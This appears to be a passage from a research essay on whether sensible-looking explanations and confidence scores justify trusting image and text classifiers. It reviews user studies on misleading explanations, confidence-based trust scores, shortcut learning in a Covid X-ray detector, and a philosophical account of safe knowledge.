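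The same may have happened with some of BigGAN's images. If a vague green shape comes with the labels "tailed frog" and "race car", most people will choose the frog and may feel certain that it is the better of the two. Participants can therefore agree strongly without recognising an object. Their agreement does show that they used the same cue, which the losing classifier either missed or gave less weight than something else.

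The eight classes are also easy for people to tell apart. ImageNet includes many dog breeds that most people confuse, and the noise ceiling would probably be much lower for those. The results cover only one definition of robustness, which limits the change to any pixel to 4/255, and one trained copy of each model. They also cover only images that BigGAN can generate, and nobody knows how often a classifier in use would be given similar images.

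The experiment's main limitation for measuring credibility is that it compares answers, not reasons. When a classifier and ten people all choose "lion", the people may have used the mane and the classifier a patch of yellow grass. Disagreement is more informative, because if a classifier strongly favors "garbage truck" where ten people are certain of "lion", it has used something that people ignored or failed to use something that they relied on. The experiment can't identify what, though.

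## Whether credible reasons justify trust in deployed classifiers

A hospital that learns that a classifier has credible reasons may take this as grounds for using it. That step depends on three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- People trust a model more when its reasons look sensible.
- A model with sensible reasons makes fewer mistakes in use.
- People can tell when sensible-looking reasons deserve trust and when they don't.

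If people trust sensible-looking reasons but can't tell which ones deserve it, explanations will raise trust in bad models as well as good ones.

### How explanations affect trust

Explanations often raise trust, but they can do so without containing anything useful. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants saw predictions from a discriminatory model along with varying amounts of information that revealed nothing about its workings or biases. The extra information made them agree with the model more often and trust it more. Even participants who saw only eight predictions, and knew only that computer scientists had built the model, agreed with it most of the time. The few who had concerns couldn't accurately say what was wrong with it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*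 (2022) cites a similar experiment, in which people followed an AI's recommendations more often when they came with explanations, even ones with random content.

Higher trust is therefore poor evidence that people have judged the reasons to be good. Specialists may be more demanding, like the dermatologist who rejected a skin-lesion network because many of its heatmaps highlighted the wrong areas.

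In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), people found a system more predictable when its explanations used saliency displays instead of bar charts, but they became no better at predicting what it would do. People who found the system more predictable did make somewhat better predictions, while those who trusted it more tended to make worse ones.

*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) is more favourable to explanations. Human judges assessed the mistakes of image classifiers, and the paper concludes that ImageNet scores vastly underestimate the classifiers' accuracy. It also reports that explanations can reduce the impact of misclassified adversarial examples on users. This would protect someone who has to act on the answer if the explanations help users notice the mistake, but not if they only make it look understandable.

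### Whether people notice bad advice

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to check claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. The workers were split into five groups of 16, and each group saw a different kind of help. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, based its explanations on Wikipedia paragraphs and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

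| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| The paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read the explanations were 74% accurate on average, about the same as people who read the paragraphs (73%), and they needed about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have examined the wrong ones more closely.

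*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines *false trust* as the share of the answers people accept that are wrong. At the rates above, 100 claims would on average include 78 right verdicts, of which people would accept about 68, and 22 wrong ones, of which they would accept about 14. False trust is then 14 / (68 + 14), or about 17%. Accepting every verdict would give a false trust of 22%, so people who read the explanations did only about 5 percentage points better.

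That person would also have been right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the participants. This is a common result. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of such experiments, describes a group of studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, but people with explanations never did better than the AI alone.

Si and colleagues had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so some of the harm may come from the verdict alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without explanations in a different task. Explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but they did not help people reject wrong advice. The share who overrode wrong advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

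People have some ability to tell correct AI suggestions from incorrect ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. They changed their minds about half the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and about a third of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Showing people the arguments for both sides can improve their judgment when a model is often wrong. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who saw both sides instead of a one-sided explanation were more accurate on the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong (56% instead of 35%) but less accurate on the others (73% instead of 87%). If these accuracies stayed the same for other models, showing both sides would cause more mistakes than it prevented whenever the model was right more than 60% of the time. In the false-trust experiment,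 where the AI was right only half the time, false trust was also lowest when people saw both the merits and the weaknesses of an answer.

Participants who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself (41% of cases). For instance, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave facts that confirmed both. Newer models probably contradict themselves less, which would make their mistakes rarer but harder to notice.

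Bad explanations can do lasting harm too. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which deliberately incorrect explanations made people worse at classifying birds, especially non-experts. In another experiment, on architectural styles, incorrect explanations also made people worse at the task when they later did it without the AI.

### Good reasons for wrong answers

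Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, offer a framework that keeps the answer and the reason apart. For an input x with the correct class y, the model's answer f(x) may or may not equal y. Its explanation A_f(x) may or may not agree with the explanation A_h(x) that a person would give. These two distinctions produce four combinations, which affect users differently:

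| Model's answer | The explanation looks sensible | The explanation looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The user is likely to accept a right answer | The user may reject a right answer, or may discover a shortcut |
| Wrong | The user may accept a mistake | The user has a warning |

The framework also includes the person's own answer, h(x), which can be wrong too. Explanations are most likely to mislead people on the tasks where they most need help. A sensible-looking explanation does little harm when the user can see the right answer, since nobody will accept "cat" for a clear picture of a dog, however good the argument. In medical diagnosis, however, the user may be unsure or mistaken, and a sensible explanation may persuade them to accept a wrong answer.

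*Fool Me Once?* (2024) measured the effect in a clinical setting by pairing right and wrong AI advice with better and worse explanations. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was relatively good, people who read a text explanation were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw no explanation. On wrong advice, people's accuracy was 6.2% lower with text than with saliency maps. Combining the two formats raised accuracy by 4.3% when both the advice and the explanation were good.

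A credibility measure that scored only the explanations would have rated the ones that misled people here higher than the others. An explanation can describe a scan correctly and still accompany the wrong diagnosis, and a rationale can change how plausible an answer seems without adding any evidence for it.

Explanations can also be deliberately deceptive. Vadillo and colleagues review research showing that people can make a biased or mistaken model's explanations look trustworthy, sometimes without reducing the model's accuracy. *From Plausible to Actionable* mentions the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a vendor's explanations as independent evidence about its model. It can learn more by altering inputs itself and checking how the model's answers change.

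### Trust scores based on confidence

Some researchers measure trustworthiness without looking at reasons at all. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, start from the idea that people lose trust in someone who is confidently wrong or hesitantly right. If a model gives an answer with confidence C, its trust score for that answer is

Q = C^α if the answer is right, and (1 − C)^β if it is wrong

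The exponents α and β control how strongly the score rewards justified confidence and penalises overconfidence. Wong and colleagues set both to 1, so a right answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.9 and a wrong answer with the same confidence scores 0.1. The model's overall score is the average over the test questions.

In one test, four image networks classified 2,500 ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50 was right on 75.6% of them, with an average confidence of 0.887 when right and 0.565 when wrong. Its score is therefore 0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × (1 − 0.565), or about 0.78. MobileNet-V1, the least accurate network, scored 0.71. The four networks ranked in the same order by score as by accuracy.

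With both exponents at 1, a developer could also raise the score by making the network overconfident, which is the fault that Wong and colleagues wanted to penalise. Suppose a network is right 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.70, matching its accuracy. Its score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it reported a confidence of 1 every time, its score would rise to 0.70.

A more basic limit appears when a model relies on a shortcut. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a hospital that trains a Covid detector on chest X-rays from two public collections, one of infected patients and one of uninfected. The X-rays in one collection show more space above the patients' shoulders, and the detector learns to use that difference. The case comes from research by DeGrave and colleagues. The invented numbers below compare this detector with a less accurate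 one that relies on the lungs.

| Detector and pictures | Share right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder space, test pictures | 95% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Lungs, test pictures | 88% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Shoulder space, new hospital | 60% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Lungs, new hospital | 85% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The detector that uses the shoulders gets the higher trust score on the test pictures. A score based on reasons, such as the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the lungs, would be higher for the other detector if the heatmaps were faithful. At the new hospital, where the space above the shoulders is no longer correlated with the disease, the other detector is clearly better.

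Wong and colleagues suggest raising β for clinical use, to penalise overconfidence more heavily. That wouldn't help here, because the shortcut causes few mistakes on the test pictures. With β = 3, the scores on those pictures are 0.91 and 0.76. The trust score correctly describes performance on the pictures used to calculate it, but it doesn't show how the classifier will perform when patients stand differently.

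The score based on reasons has the opposite weakness. The hospital might learn from it that the lung detector is using the shoulders, but not how often the detector is right, because a detector could use only the lungs and still be wrong half the time.

The evidence is mixed on whether sensible reasons make real models more reliable. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues found that expert concepts protected their bird classifier from a shortcut, but Ferreira and colleagues found that agreement with human rationales didn't predict how well text classifiers performed on new data.

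### An audit of confidence and reasons

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, examined both confidence and reasons in five "decision models", which are language models adapted to return a probability for each option in a fixed list without writing any text. Companies use them for quick decisions such as routing messages. The five models had 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

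One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. On 300 ordinary pairs, the smallest model was right 86.3% of the time, with an average confidence of 84.8%. Delaunay then used 300 pairs from HANS, which tests whether models rely on shared words. For example, "The nurse near the lawyer slept" contains "the lawyer slept" but doesn't imply that the lawyer slept. On these pairs, the model's accuracy fell to 66.3% (guessing would give 50%), but its average confidence rose slightly to 87.6%. The four larger models were 89% to 94% accurate.

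The model's confidence did not reveal the failure, and its reasons might not have either. Delaunay compared the most influential words in the ordinary pairs with words that at least two of three people had marked. For the smallest model's choices, 57% to 59% of the top words matched, depending on the attribution method, compared with 22% for a random ranking. A reviewer could reasonably have found these reasons fairly credible.

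A list of influential words can't reveal this kind of shortcut. In the example, both "lawyer" and "slept" are relevant, and a person might mark them too. The model's mistake is ignoring how the words fit together. The comparison also covered only pairs that the model had classified correctly, so it might have missed worse reasons behind the wrong answers.

Another task used invented notes about emergency patients, in which Delaunay's program had planted the sentences that determine each case's urgency. For two models, about 48% to 49% of the most influential words came from those sentences, but one model chose the right level of urgency 97.3% of the time and the other only 63.7%. This is weak evidence, since the comparison of reasons used just 12 notes per model, but it gives no sign that more credible models were more reliable.

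Delaunay later reduced the smallest model's overconfidence with a standard adjustment, which cut the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on HANS from about 21 percentage points to 4. But the adjustment doesn't change the answers, so the model was still wrong on a third of the pairs. The adjustment also required other examples from HANS, so somebody already had to know about the shortcut.

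The audit also found that the "confidence" these models output differs from the probability of their answer. One model gave three options probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, but its confidence was 0.632, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are. A correct answer would add either 0.896 or 0.632 to Wong and colleagues' trust score, depending on which number someone used. Scores for different models are comparable only if they are calculated with the same definition of confidence.

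### Whether robustness is enough

Vandenburgh gives a philosophical account of trust, in which trusting a model means treating its output as enough for belief. He argues that trust requires more than a high share of right answers. If 2% of patients have a disease, for example, a model that labels everyone healthy is right 98% of the time but gives a doctor no information about any particular patient.

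He proposes that people should trust a model only if they can *know* that its outputs are correct, and that knowledge requires *safety*. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief, but a minute later the clock would have misled them. For a classifier, let w be the actual situation and d(w, w′) the distance between it and another possible situation w′. An output is safe if it is also true in every situation w′ with d(w, w′) < ε in which the model gives that output.

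This resembles the definition of adversarial robustness, but the distance is between situations, not pixel values. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, most of the pixels in an X-ray may change, although the situation is almost the same. Conversely, a hacker could replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's. The two pictures would be identical, but this would take an unusual chain of events.

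Vandenburgh concludes that a model needs to be robust only in the conditions it is likely to face. A person can be fooled by a mule painted to look like a zebra and still know that the striped animals in an ordinary zoo are zebras. Similarly, a classifier that an attacker could fool may be trustworthy in a hospital that keeps attackers away from the inputs. A classifier that checks pictures on social media needs more protection, because attacks there are common.

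Safety also depends on where people use the model. Suppose a Covid detector flags every patient with Covid and every patient with SARS, a related disease. In a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, 99% of the flagged patients have Covid. With 50 SARS patients, only 67% do. The detector is the same in both cases, but in the second, any of its Covid diagnoses could easily have been wrong.

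On this account, sensible reasons may seem unnecessary. They don't guarantee safety, since the detector in the SARS example could look only at the lungs, as a doctor would, and still be unsafe. Vandenburgh also describes a model that is safe despite using an irrelevant feature. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and should output the value of x. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. When both inputs are 1, an attribution would correctly show that y contributed to z, but y never changes the answer, which is always right. A hospital might therefore test a detector in the conditions it expects and ignore the detector's reasons.

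One reply, suggested by the Covid case, is that explanations can point to features nobody had thought to test. Nobody fully knows in advance what conditions a model will meet. The hospital, for example, didn't know that its two collections differed in the space above the shoulders, so it would not have thought to test the effect of changing that space. DeGrave and colleagues used explanations to create pictures that combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from pictures of Covid patients, and the detector did worse on them.

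Vandenburgh agrees that right reasons matter, and he treats a suspicious explanation as evidence of a problem that further tests could overturn. That seems right. If a heatmap highlights the shoulders, the hospital has something specific to test. If it highlights the lungs, a change in how patients stand is less likely to cause errors, but other changes, such as an increase in SARS, still could.

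The reply also depends on readers of the explanation recognising a bad reason. The experiments with users suggest that many won't, particularly when the explanation is fluent text about an unfamiliar subject. The reply therefore supports having specialists search for suspicious reasons before a hospital adopts a model, and then testing those suspicions with altered inputs. It gives much less support to showing users explanations afterwards and expecting them to catch the mistakes.
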